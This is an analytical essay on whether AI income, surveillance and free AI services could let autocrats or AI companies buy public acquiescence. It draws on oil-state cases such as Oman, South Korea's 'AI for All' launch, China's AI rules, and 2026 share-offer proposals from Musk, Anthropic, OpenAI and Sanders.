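Redistribution would prevent poverty, but *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if people lived mainly on state support, the state would gain economic leverage over them and they would lose theirs over the state. Protecting people from neglect in this way could therefore make them dependent on the state, which is the danger described in the pacification argument.

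### Why some oil rulers pay and others don't

If the intelligence curse argument is right, rulers would neglect their citizens, whereas the pacification argument implies that they would treat them generously. Oil states provide examples of both. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the early 1970s, and both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. By 2010, child mortality in Oman had fallen from 159 to 9 deaths per thousand births. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality had fallen only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle controlled the oil money.

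Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers with oil revenue prefer to keep it, but pay for broad welfare when an organised movement with popular support threatens to take over the central government. Separatist revolts don't have this effect, because people who want their own state are hard to win over with welfare, and rulers usually respond to them with military force. Rulers without oil may face the same threat from a national movement but struggle to afford both an army and broad welfare.

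The case of Oman suggested the theory. Sultan Said bin Taimur refused to share the country's new oil income and thought schools would encourage rebellion. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," he told British diplomats. His 1968 budget gave 75% to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education.

A revolt that began in 1965 in Dhofar, in southern Oman, became openly Marxist in 1968 and set out to overthrow the whole regime. When a second group formed in the north and attacked the armed forces there in 1970, the sultan's son Qaboos deposed his father with British support. Within days he ordered schools, clinics and water supplies, because he believed development was needed to prevent a revolution. Oman had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973. Military spending also grew, since there was enough oil money for both.

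British diplomats reported as early as 1970 that the beginnings of civilian government were winning some Dhofaris back. The rebels had lost by 1976, but by then Oman also had a much stronger army, and Iranian troops had joined the fighting. The case is therefore better evidence of why the ruler made the payments than of how much they achieved.

To see whether the pattern was general, Eibl and Hertog compared countries that faced such movements with weighted combinations of countries that did not. In oil-rich states that faced them, secondary-school enrolment was about 15 percentage points higher over the following 15 years than it would otherwise have been, and access to health care and education became more equal. Oil-poor states showed no consistent improvement, nor did oil-rich states that faced separatists instead.

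The enrolment result is based on only nine oil-rich countries that faced such a threat. The overall pattern held for left-wing movements but not for religious or fascist ones, perhaps because the left demanded redistribution. The pattern also disappeared when Eibl and Hertog replaced oil income with income from other minerals or aid, although those sums were much smaller. AI income may therefore not have the same effect.

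Still, the findings suggest why rulers with unearned income sometimes neglect their citizens and sometimes spend generously on them. The income lets them spend, but it takes an organised threat to make them want to. Saudi Arabia's spending packages of 2011 fit this account. AI might supply the income while helping the police break up opposition movements before they become a threat. The table combines the theories to show what this would imply for a self-interested autocrat, though no study has tested all of it.

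| | State lives mainly on people's work | State lives mainly on AI income |
|---|---|---|
| Police can't find organisers | Broad benefits, schools and clinics | Neglect until an organised movement appears, then generous welfare, as in Oman |
| Police can find organisers | Schools, with slower growth in welfare, as in Xu's counties | Little political or economic reason to provide anything |

People who warn of an intelligence curse accept the Omani example but doubt it would be repeated. They think AI surveillance would expose most threats early, and that armed drones could make an uprising hopeless. They also expect rulers to withdraw concessions once the danger has passed, which is the commitment problem again. Eibl and Hertog instead expect welfare to persist because cutting it gives opponents something to unite around. But this protection would also weaken if police could stop people from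 organising against the cuts.

### When a ruler would still provide services

*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes *relative disempowerment*, in which people lose influence over the economy and the state but stay comfortable or even grow richer, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Pacification would be a form of relative disempowerment, while the worst outcomes predicted under the intelligence curse would be absolute.

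Economic growth would make it cheaper to keep citizens comfortable. If a country spends 20% of its income to support its people and the economy then grows tenfold, the same support costs 2%. A ruler might keep paying that out of habit or mild goodwill. However, *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that AI operations could compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. Food and housing might then become more expensive, even if entertainment and advice were almost free.

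A selfish ruler would also compare the cost of a benefit with the risk it removes. Suppose he values his position at 100 billion, has a 1% chance of losing it each year, and could halve that chance by giving 50 million people a benefit. That reduction is worth 500 million a year to him, or 10 per person. If surveillance had already reduced his risk to 0.1% a year, halving it would be worth only 1 per person.

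An AI assistant might cost less than that, but a living income certainly would not. A secure autocrat might therefore give everyone a chatbot and let hospitals and housing decay. The services that AI makes cheapest are the most likely to survive, but they don't provide food. In the earlier price-of-acquiescence model, though, a universal service hardly lowers his risk unless it makes people more content with the regime.

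*Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) found that transferring a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, but a small share can trigger it. Direct payments to people were better at preventing conflict than transfers to regional governments. If AI income works similarly, a token dividend might be more dangerous to a ruler than no dividend at all.

Unlike a cheque, a digital service also produces information about the people who use it. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* that China's transport networks, payment systems and smart-city projects all feed data into surveillance. A state that wanted to find radicals would have reason to offer an AI assistant to everybody, even if it didn't care whether they were grateful. Surveillance could therefore replace expensive benefits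 while making cheap digital ones more attractive to the state.

Until machines can replace the army and police, a ruler also has to consider soldiers and police officers, whose parents and children use public hospitals and schools. He could reserve good services for those families, as some dictatorships did with early pensions, but with a large security force, the scheme would still cover many people.

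### How AI could fail an autocrat

All this assumes that surveillance works well enough to replace benefits. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) doubt this in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, because every system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for flagging someone. The police will harass and anger many innocent people if the threshold is low, and miss real opponents if it is high.

As in the earlier example of a protest classifier, most of the people flagged would be harmless, and the imbalance grows as real threats become rarer. If one person in 10,000 is a threat, a system that correctly classifies 99% of both threats and innocent people would flag 99 of the 100 threats among a million people, along with about 10,000 innocent people.

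Better accuracy would change this arithmetic a great deal, though Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of computing power can change it. If the system were right 99.99% of the time, it would flag about 100 innocent people along with the 100 threats. That accuracy may be impossible for predicting political behaviour, since people hide their intentions and change their minds. If so, the limit would come from the difficulty of predicting people, and the rarity of dissidents would matter much less.

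Police can also check a warning before they act on it. In the earlier example of a county with 500 organisers, a system that was 99% accurate would flag about 5,500 people, and pursuing them all would cost 11 million, slightly more than the benefit. If officers could first check each suspect for 50 and clear the innocent, the total would fall to about 1.3 million. Anastasopoulos and Lian think such checks would create a bottleneck, but AI could do some of the checking. They accept that AI is already good at recognising people the police have on file.

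Their objection about human behaviour is harder to answer. People who know which words or journeys attract attention stop using them, so a system trained on past dissidents may miss new ones. Local officials also distort the data. They may exaggerate threats if their superiors reward vigilance, or hide unrest if their superiors reward calm, and AI can't correct for protests that nobody recorded.

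China's pandemic health codes show how officials can use such a system. An app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and a red code could stop them from travelling or even leaving home. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly gave bank customers red codes to keep them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. The tactic worked as repression, but it also showed people that officials could misuse a health measure for political purposes.

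That November, protests against pandemic controls broke out in several cities. The government dropped most of the controls in December, while the police detained or pressured some protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as a failure of surveillance. A heavily surveilled public also won a concession, although economic strain contributed to the decision.

Carrozza and colleagues add that recorded protests in China have continued to increase as surveillance has grown, though they concede that there might have been even more without it. A rising national total can't show whether surveillance deters protest. Beraja and colleagues' comparison of prefectures is better evidence because it shows how places with different amounts of technology responded to similar conditions. The two findings are compatible, since facial recognition can deter some protests while unpaid wages and seized land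 cause others.

Rulers do not necessarily become more generous when surveillance fails, as Iran shows. The government installed cameras to identify women who broke its dress code, but many women continued to defy it. In January 2026, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces, and the government used guns against them. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived through extreme violence, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000.

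AI may make less difference to established dictatorships than to governments that are becoming authoritarian. China already had neighbourhood committees and local police stations before it added cameras and software. Carrozza and colleagues argue that a government without such a network can now buy much of that capability as a package. If so, the clearest cases of surveillance replacing welfare might appear in weak democracies, where leaders still have some reason to offer benefits because they have to win elections.

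Autocrats could also lose control of the technology itself. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch 2025) argues that authoritarian states are as vulnerable as democracies to AI systems that act beyond the reach of law and government. The argument comes from legal theory and has no data on how either kind of state has fared, but it gives a reason to doubt that automation would make a ruler safe. *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that AI officials would not build independent power bases or challenge authority, but only if the government succeeded in controlling them.

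Even software that follows every order needs people to maintain it. Xu suggests that digital surveillance could lower the risk of a coup by making dictators less reliant on soldiers. But it would also make them more reliant on the engineers and suppliers who could switch the system off or give someone else control of it. A ruler would have good reason to pay a few hundred of these specialists well and watch them closely, but this would not benefit the rest of the population.

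## AI services governments now provide and how citizens respond

The most ambitious plan for a national AI assistant comes from a democracy, South Korea, which intends to launch "AI for All" on 15 December 2026. The service will offer the country's 51 million residents a free general-purpose chatbot and help them find and apply for public services.

### What South Korea is building

The science ministry announced the project in July, promising no fees and no usage limits. *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* (Koh, 2026), published on the government's official website, gives two reasons for it. The government wants to narrow the gap between people who use AI and people who don't, and to rely less on foreign companies, which restrict their free versions and could raise prices or end a service at any time. Both reasons are plausible. The second is the same worry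 about dependence on a provider, but here a whole country depends on a foreign firm.

Three groups of companies will run competing versions of South Korea's "AI for everyone" service, according to *SKT by Phone, Kakao by KakaoTalk, KT by TV* (Kim Dong-won, 2026). People will reach SK Telecom's version by phone call or text message, and Kakao's through KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. KT's will also work on television. According to *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* (Nam, 2026), at least half the models in each version must be Korean ones that their developers trained independently. Korean models from other companies must also account for at least 30% of each version's model use. This should make a faulty model easier to replace, because each version will already work with models from several developers.

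The ministry planned a trial version for late September, but the companies moved it to October and began with closed tests. The first public version will be mainly a chatbot. More specialised agents, which can carry out tasks such as booking train tickets, should follow in 2027.

The project had no budget in 2026, so the government lent the companies computer chips. Each group received 512 Nvidia B200 processors, twice the number in the July plan, according to *SKT Phone, KT Everyday Services, Kakao KakaoTalk* (Seo Hyo-bin, 2026). The government has set aside 250 billion won for 2027. A ministry official quoted in *Will 'AI for All' Be Tied Together?* (Ahn Se-jun, 2026) said 170 billion is for renting about 2,000 processors, 30 billion for direct support to the three groups, and 50 billion for developing agents.

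That comes to about 4,900 won per resident, roughly the price of a coffee. In 2025 the same government gave every citizen spending coupons worth at least 150,000 won, about thirty times as much. It therefore already had a more direct way to buy gratitude, if that was its aim. But the assistant could be worth far more to a user than it costs the state, especially to someone who would otherwise pay for a subscription.

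The promise of unlimited use may be hard to keep. Nam estimates that 256 processors could serve about 18.4 million people a day if each asked four short questions of a medium-sized model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its answers). At that rate, the 1,536 processors now assigned could serve about 110 million. But SK Telecom has developed a model with 500 billion parameters, about seven times as many. If it could serve only a seventh as many people, capacity would fall to about 15 million, below the 23 million Koreans who already use generative AI. Long conversations and agents would reduce capacity further.

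President Lee Jae Myung could lose support if access is later restricted, because the service was one of his main campaign pledges. He told his cabinet on 1 December that the service must not fail (Choi Ki-chang, 2026, *Lee "Opposes Free" AI for All*).

### Identity, records and payment for data

Unlike questions about recipes, requests for official documents require an AI assistant's operator to know who is asking. SK Telecom plans to connect its assistant to Government24, the state's online services portal, and to PASS, an identity verification app. Users could then obtain 83 kinds of certificate, according to *Three Companies Compete with 'AI Secretaries'* (Choi Hye-rim and Yoon Hong-jip, 2026). The company also plans to offer medical information based on health records and to book hospital appointments.

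AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026) reports that the service will also detect users' locations to suggest relevant services. An operator could therefore hold a person's identity, location, health information and questions in one place. Each has legitimate uses, but together they are much of what an official would need to single out a critic.

People will probably have to register separately with each of the three services, which would make it harder to combine everything they ask into a single record. Other protections were still unsettled in late November, shortly before the launch. A government agency was discussing privacy and safety measures with the companies, while the ministry was negotiating with other departments for access to public data.

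From 9 March 2027, a change in South Korean law will allow companies to develop AI with personal data under special conditions. Draft regulations would require them to name a person responsible for the data and to delete it when they no longer need it (Park Jin-young, 2026, *Responsible Person Required When Using Personal Data for AI*). Deletion would limit what a later government could search, provided someone checked that companies had done it.

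Lee has gone further and proposed a "data dividend" that would pay users for sharing records of how they use the assistant, with more benefits for those who use it more. He told the cabinet that a completely free service was undesirable because people place little value on free things. Users might pay a fee and get it back in local currency, which they can spend at nearby businesses. According to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026), his science minister still described the service as free the next day, so it may start free and change later.

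Critics and supporters of the government could earn a data dividend on the same terms, so it would not be politically conditional. But it would give poorer people the strongest reason to hand over their records. It would also reward heavy use, which tends to increase dependence.

Lee's other idea, giving citizens coupons to spend with whichever company they preferred, would have the opposite effect. Companies would have to compete for the money, and users could switch if a service got worse. But if the coupons covered only the three approved services, they would not help someone whom the state had told all three to exclude.

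### How easily Koreans could leave

Most Koreans who use generative AI already rely on foreign services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Korea's science minister says the technology behind AI for All is about 90% as good as some foreign companies' paid services. Losing AI for All would be a minor inconvenience for people who already use foreign services, so a threat to withdraw it would deter few of them.

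Dependence could be greater among older people who have never used a chatbot and learn to get certificates by phoning SK Telecom's assistant. They could still use Government24 directly if it remained open and they knew how. The risk would increase if public offices closed their counters because most people had switched to the assistant, but no published plan for AI for All includes this.

The state can also withdraw its support from a company. A ministry official told reporters that usage figures in about March 2027 would probably determine how much processor funding each company received. All three companies aim for about 5 million monthly users by the end of 2026, which is ambitious for services that open in mid-December. A company that fell far behind might lose funding, but its users could move to another.

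The government has said it does not intend to fund the service forever. Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, wrote in July that the state would carry the early risk and step back once the market could sustain itself, as Choi Ki-chang (2026) reports in *Securing AI Sovereignty Through AI for All*. If the funding ended, the companies would keep the users and the records, and the government would lose its financial hold over the service. A government trying to entrench itself would be unlikely to plan for this, although governments often find subsidies hard to end.

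All three services will display the "AI for All" brand beside their own names, partly to publicise the government's AI policy. Users may still credit the companies rather than Lee.

### A US chatbot and services in two autocracies

The United States has taken a different approach, with an official chatbot on the portal America.gov (Engadget, September 2026). If people use such a chatbot only to find information about public services, it gives the government very little power over them, because they can get the same information from agencies' websites or a commercial assistant.

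The United Arab Emirates ties digital services more closely to identity. Residents use UAE Pass, the national digital identity, to sign in to Abu Dhabi's TAMM app, which offers hundreds of government services and includes an AI assistant. In 2025 the emirate committed 13 billion dirhams over three years to becoming an "AI-native" government by 2027. Its reasons, much like South Korea's, were efficiency and economic growth.

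The app's political effect would be hard to detect. About nine in ten residents of the Emirates are foreigners, whom the government can deport. The country also bans political parties and has imprisoned critics. Its residents were politically quiet long before they could renew a licence through an AI assistant, so their quiet now is poor evidence that the assistant pacifies them.

China has gone furthest in writing political control into the rules for AI services. Since January 2023 it has required companies that offer AI-generated content to verify users' identities, for example by phone number or identity card. Rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 ban content inciting people to subvert state power. A company that finds a user doing something illegal with its service must take measures such as warning the user, restricting functions or suspending service. It must also keep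 a record and report the user to the authorities.

Many kinds of political organising are illegal in China, so a user who asked for help with a banned protest could lose the service and attract police attention. The assistant is therefore a conditional benefit, as defined here. The same rules prohibit companies from collecting unnecessary personal information, but this is weak protection for a user they must report.

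Chinese users can choose among several good assistants, but every legal provider must follow the same rules, and the government blocks ChatGPT. Competition therefore protects users from a company's poor service but not from the state. South Koreans are better off because they can use foreign assistants that their government does not control.

Local governments in China also use AI to deliver services. In February 2025, the Futian district of Shenzhen announced 70 "AI employees", built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to help with tasks such as handling documents and residents' requests. They appear to be meant mainly to save officials' time. There is little public evidence about whether they make residents more content with the district government, or whether officials use the requests to identify people they consider troublemakers.

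### How people react to AI in government

Survey experiments provide some evidence about whether good AI services would win support for governments. *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, the 2025 study that included the hypothetical failing welfare agency, also covered taxation and law enforcement. The researchers varied what respondents read about the use of AI, then asked them how much they trusted the institution and how much control they felt citizens had.

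Respondents who read descriptions of efficiency gains trusted the institution more but felt that citizens had less control. Both trust and perceived control fell sharply when the descriptions emphasised the risks that people might be unable to understand the system's decisions, challenge them, or return the work to human officials.

The first result gives the pacification argument some support, because people can become more trusting even as they feel their influence shrinking. In the protest model, *a* measures how far a benefit makes someone content with politics. The gain in trust would make *a* positive, but the feeling of lost control could reduce it or even make it negative. The experiment can't determine which effect would be stronger, because no one in it had to give up a protest or change their vote.

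The second result suggests that the gain in trust is fragile. A single well-publicised failure might lower real users' trust as a paragraph about risk lowered respondents' trust. The effect might also be smaller, because people who have used an assistant happily for two years can weigh the news against their own experience, which respondents reading about a fictional agency could not do.

An experiment in China found a similar reaction to information about the risks of social credit systems, a related technology that rates people's and companies' trustworthiness. Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) surveyed 750 college students in three regions for *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*. Support fell when the researchers told students that the state could use the systems for repression. Telling them that the systems helped maintain social order did not raise support.

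Chinese respondents may hide criticism from interviewers, but that probably doesn't explain why these students became more critical after reading about repression, which should make people more cautious about criticising the government. But college students aren't typical of the population, and a rating system is much less useful to them than an assistant. They might have been more forgiving of a service they used every day.

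Both experiments imply that a government gains more support when people notice the convenience and don't think about the risks. This gives it a reason to keep failures and misuse quiet. South Korean law imposes extra duties on AI used in public services, but the country has yet to build the capacity to evaluate how AI affects those services, as Haggard (2026) argues in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*. Until it does, journalists and users may be the first to discover that an assistant gives some people worse answers.

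### Whether any government has bought quiescence with AI

There is no well-documented case of a government using an AI service to pacify its citizens. To establish one, researchers would need evidence both that officials offered the service to reduce opposition and that opposition fell because of it. Opportunities to misuse a service are much easier to find, but they are not evidence that either happened.

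The South Korean government's stated aims are access, national security and a stronger AI industry, and its spending fits them. The rule on domestic models, for example, helps Korean developers but would do nothing to calm protesters. Lee presumably also hopes that keeping a popular pledge will win votes, as elected politicians usually do. The service has not opened, so there can be no evidence yet of its effect on the wider public.

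South Korea also gives some reason to doubt that convenient services keep people quiet. The country had one of the world's most advanced digital governments in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Huge crowds protested, and parliament impeached him within two weeks. Martial law is an extreme provocation, so people might still put up with smaller abuses from a government that serves them well.

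China has the clearest opportunity to use AI assistants for political ends, because its rules combine verified identities, a duty to report users and the power to cut them off. Its officials have also used other benefits, such as Dibao, for control. This makes political use more plausible there than in South Korea, but doesn't prove that it has happened.

The lack of a documented case is only modestly reassuring, because the services are new and a government that used one in this way would have reason to hide it. Researchers could look for such use by adapting Pan's experiment with county web forums. They could send an assistant the same request from many accounts, some of which had criticised the government, and compare the speed and quality of the answers. In a country where companies must report users to the police, they would have to avoid putting real people's accounts at risk.

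## How AI firms could buy public tolerance

An AI company can't arrest people for marching against it, so the expected punishment in the earlier protest model, *c*, would be close to zero. The company can suspend a critic's account, but the critic can usually move to a rival, and other customers may follow.

A company needs less from the public than a dictator does. It needs regulators to approve its products and building plans, legislators not to break it up, and voters not to pressure either group to act against it. It can get all of this even if most people dislike it. AI companies could try to win this tolerance by offering free or cheap access, by giving the public a financial stake, or by becoming necessary to the government.

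### Users as political allies

*Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2020) argues that large platforms draw political power from their customers. Older accounts of business power emphasise lobbying, or politicians' fear that a company will move its investment and jobs elsewhere. Platforms have another advantage because millions of people rely on them for shopping, travel or information. These users tend to see new rules as a threat to their convenience, and politicians hesitate to annoy them. This alliance between platforms and users is mostly tacit, so users don't have to organise or even like the company.

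An AI company can tell all its users that a proposed law would take a benefit away from them, rather than threatening to take it away from one opponent, as a dictator can. Suppose a woman values her AI assistant at 200 a year and a privacy rule at 30. If she thinks the rule would make the assistant slightly worse, reducing its value to her by 10, she supports the rule. If the company convinces her that the rule has a one-in-four chance of closing the service, she expects to lose 50 and opposes it. The company's influence over her depends on whether she believes the warning.

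Uber used this approach in New York in 2015. Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to limit the growth of large ride-hailing companies to about 1% for a year while the city studied traffic. Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app, which showed users long waits or no cars and invited them to email the mayor and city council. It also paid for television advertisements and won the support of the state's governor. The city dropped the plan that July.

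Uber's victory lasted until 2018, when the council froze most new licences for hired cars after several drivers had killed themselves and traffic had worsened. But Uber had used the delay to grow. The city now had more than 100,000 hired cars, up from about 63,000 in 2015, and the freeze left them on the road. Culpepper and Thelen expect platforms to lose influence when an event makes people think as citizens rather than as customers, and the drivers' deaths may have had that effect.

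In March 2024 TikTok urged its users to phone Congress to oppose a bill that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. Calls overwhelmed congressional offices, but a committee approved the bill 50–0 the same day. The House passed it 352–65 the following week, and it became law in April. The campaign probably strengthened some members' suspicion that a foreign-owned app could steer American politics. TikTok's popularity may have helped it later. President Trump credited the app with winning him young voters and repeatedly delayed enforcement of the law.

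More than a billion people use AI, which gives AI companies many potential allies. The protest over GPT-4o showed that some users care enough about a particular model to fight for it. When a rule affects only one company, competition limits that company's power because its users can switch. But a rule for the whole industry affects the substitutes too, so even companies that compete fiercely for customers could appeal to them together.

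Some free access goes to people with more influence than the average user. Anthropic has offered 10,000 scientists its Claude assistant, free at first. Fortune (2026) reports that it is also paying fellows, known as the Claude Corps, and giving at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each and free credits. These offers may simply be philanthropy or marketing, since a laboratory that gets used to Claude may later pay for it. But a charity that hopes for another grant has a reason not to criticise the company.

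### Pullman's town and Facebook's free internet

Generosity has failed even where a company had far more control over people than any AI firm has now. George Pullman, who made railway sleeping cars, built a model town for his workers near Chicago in the early 1880s. It had brick houses, parks, a library and a theatre, and Pullman expected these good surroundings to keep his workers content and prevent strikes. His company owned all the houses and wouldn't sell them.

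During the depression that began in 1893, the company cut wages by about a quarter on average but left rents unchanged and still paid shareholders their usual dividend. The workers went on strike in May 1894, and railway workers across the country supported them by refusing to handle trains with Pullman cars. Federal troops helped break the strike. Four years later, the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to sell the housing.

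Pullman's workers risked losing their homes as well as their jobs, so under the protest model they had strong reasons to stay quiet. But the wage cuts gave them all the same grievance at once, and they lived next door to one another. Because Pullman was both employer and landlord, they also blamed one company for low pay and high rent. In *A Modern Lear*, the social reformer Jane Addams compared George Pullman to King Lear, as a benefactor who expected gratitude and wouldn't let people run their own lives. An AI company that paid dividends to people whose jobs it had automated would risk a similar reaction.

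Facebook's Free Basics met resistance before it could make many people dependent. From 2015 it gave some Indian mobile customers free access to a small set of websites, including Facebook. Critics objected that Facebook controlled which sites could join, and argued that networks should treat all websites alike. When India's telecoms regulator asked for opinions, Facebook encouraged its users to send a prepared message of support. About 1.9 million of the 2.4 million responses came through this campaign.

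The regulator complained that these messages didn't answer its questions. In February 2016 it banned data plans that charged different prices for different content, and Facebook withdrew Free Basics from India. Most of the people who sent the messages already had internet access, so they would lose little if the regulator blocked Free Basics, whereas Uber's customers in New York were defending a service they used. The regulator also didn't have to win elections, so mass messages threatened it less than they would a city council.

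### The offers of 2026

Several AI companies went beyond free services in 2026 and offered the public a share of their wealth. The largest offer to individuals came from Elon Musk, whose rocket company SpaceX absorbed his AI company, xAI, in February. On 19 October he promised every American child one SpaceX share, and in November he raised it to two, one from the company and one from himself. The children will hold the shares in Trump Accounts, a new kind of investment account for minors.

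Lin (2026) reports in *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'* that the two SpaceX shares pledged to each child were worth about $255 when Musk doubled the pledge. That comes to nearly $18 billion across about 70 million accounts, although SpaceX has limited its half to active accounts and hasn't said whether accounts parents haven't claimed will qualify. The share price had already fallen about 13% since the first promise, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*. Families generally can't sell donated shares for five years or until the end of the year the child turns 17, whichever comes first. Musk says he will give another share every year.

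Anthropic announced its offer a day before Musk's first promise. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new public benefit fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50%. If it does so after the first rise, the fund will own 7% of a company worth 1.5 times as much, so its holding will be worth 2.1 times the original amount. The fund could donate to charities or directly pay particular groups, such as workers harmed by AI.

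Anthropic will own the fund outright. Cellini (2026) points out in *A Share of the Rent* that a company of this type, unlike a private foundation, doesn't have to pay out a minimum amount each year. Anthropic promises not to use the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations. That rules out the most direct way of buying influence, but a group that wants money from the fund may still avoid criticising Anthropic. A universal benefit would not create this incentive.

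OpenAI proposed a national wealth fund in April. In June, Trump confirmed that his administration was discussing a public stake in AI and said it would make the public a partner in the industry's growth, according to Asianet Newsable. In July, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion (Ya Libnan's *OpenAI proposes handing 5% stake to the Trump administration* (2026)). Under the proposal, other American AI companies would give similar stakes. A CNBC headline quoted by Cellini described the idea as a way "to address political blowback".

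Senator Bernie Sanders would make the transfer compulsory. His bill, introduced in June, would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. His office expects the resulting public fund to hold about $7 trillion. A seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions that harm the public. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the proposal a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*).

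| Proposal | What the public would get | Effect on control | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Two shares per eligible child, worth about $255 in November | Musk keeps about 82% of SpaceX's votes | First transfers due in December, Musk's own in June 2027 |
| Anthropic | A fund with 5% of the company's shares, possibly more later | The company owns the fund | Announced, subject to stockholder approval |
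| OpenAI | A government stake of 5% | Not settled | Early talks, with no later progress reported |
| Sanders | A fund with about half the stock of the largest AI companies | A public commission votes the shares | Introduced in the Senate |

The voluntary offers would leave control almost unchanged. SpaceX's new shares reduce other shareholders' ownership by about 0.5%, but their voting power by only about 0.1%, because Musk's main holding carries ten votes a share. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that one special share gives Anthropic's seven founders 50.1% of the general vote. A separate trust elects four of the company's seven directors, and neither arrangement gives the public a say.

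### Whether shareholders would protect the firm

People who own shares in a company lose money when a new law makes it less profitable, so they might oppose a law they would otherwise support. But the sums in Musk's offer are small. If a safety rule reduced SpaceX's value by a fifth, a child with two shares would lose about $51. A family worried about its electricity bills or a parent's job would be unlikely to change sides over that. After 17 annual gifts at the same price, the loss would be about $430, which might matter more.

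The effect on governments could be stronger. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that a stake would give the government a vested interest when it decides whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. This conflict of interest was already a practical concern in July, because OpenAI had recently delayed a wide release at the administration's request, according to CTV News. WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that experts warn public ownership could blur the line between the state's roles as shareholder and regulator.

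The government already has a financial interest in company profits because it taxes them. At the 21% federal tax rate, it receives 21 cents of each dollar of taxable profit. If it also owned 5% of the company, it would have a claim on about 4 of the remaining 79 cents, for a total of about 25 cents. By this measure, a 5% stake adds little to the conflict of interest the government already has with every business it taxes.

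A stake in one company differs from a tax in other ways, however. If OpenAI loses customers to a competitor, the treasury can tax the competitor's profits instead, but it can't recover the fall in the value of its OpenAI shares. Shares also have a visible price that a president can boast about, even when the company makes no taxable profit. Trump criticised Intel's management before the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker in August 2025. Zhao Ying (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Proposes Giving the US Government 5% of Its Shares* that he then became a supporter. This may have encouraged OpenAI to expect the same treatment, though one case can't show that ownership changed his mind.

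There is better evidence that regulators go easier on organisations the state owns outright. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared publicly and privately owned American power plants, hospitals and water utilities. The public ones broke clean-air and drinking-water laws more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them. A 5% shareholding is a much weaker connection than full ownership, so its effect would probably be smaller.

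By the same reasoning, Sanders's proposal would create a bigger financial conflict than OpenAI's. If the public owned half of an AI company, it would have a combined interest of about 60 cents in each dollar of profit. A rule that cut the value of a $7 trillion fund by 10% would cost $700 billion, or about $2,000 per American. A similar fall in OpenAI's proposed stake would cost about $13 per American. Sanders's commission would have the votes to restrain the companies, but it would face pressure to protect the fund.

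Supporters of public stakes see them mainly as a fair way to share wealth. If AI moves income from workers to shareholders, people who own no shares will fall behind unless someone gives them some. Altman has argued that a public stake is the best way to share the gains. OpenAI's charitable foundation wrote in May that people should have a voice in economic change as well as help coping with it, according to Zhao. Sanders's proposal would give the public a direct role in deciding AI's future, while the 5% stake has no settled voting arrangement.

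An owner may also want stricter safety rules, because a serious accident could destroy the value of her shares. And a public fund doesn't have to keep its AI shares. OpenAI's plan drew on Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth in other assets and pays residents an annual dividend. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI's proposed fund would also hold diversified assets. If the fund sold most of its AI shares, the public would have less reason to protect AI companies, though it would benefit less if they kept growing.

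Alaskans do defend their dividend. In 1999, more than 80% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. In 2020, voters also rejected higher taxes on large oil producers, but the industry spent heavily on that campaign, and many Alaskans depend on oil for work. Neither vote shows that receiving the dividend made people more loyal to oil companies.

Financial help could also come from taxes instead of company gifts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested funding a basic income by taxing relevant companies or capital gains. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, says AI leaders want basic income partly for political stability, though none of the statements quoted there gives that reason. A company could not cut off its critics from a tax-funded income, and an unconditional income might strengthen recipients' bargaining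 power.

### Becoming necessary to government

A company that the state can't easily replace may not need to be popular. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their assistants to American federal agencies for $1 for the first year, and Google charged even less. Low introductory prices are common in business, but they also let officials build their work around a product before paying full price. In June 2026, the White House told national security agencies to adopt commercial AI models faster, while officials were discussing the OpenAI stake.

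Unlike an alliance with users, this dependence could protect a company even when voters want it penalized. If tax inspectors or soldiers can't work without its model, officials may avoid a penalty that would interrupt the service. The effect would be strongest where an agency had given up its own staff and used only one supplier, and weaker under a plan with several developers, like South Korea's.

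So far the American government has been willing to act against its own suppliers. In February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. He gave the Defense Department six months to replace them, and Anthropic challenged the government's actions in court. The six months suggest that the department depended on the models, but not enough to prevent the order.

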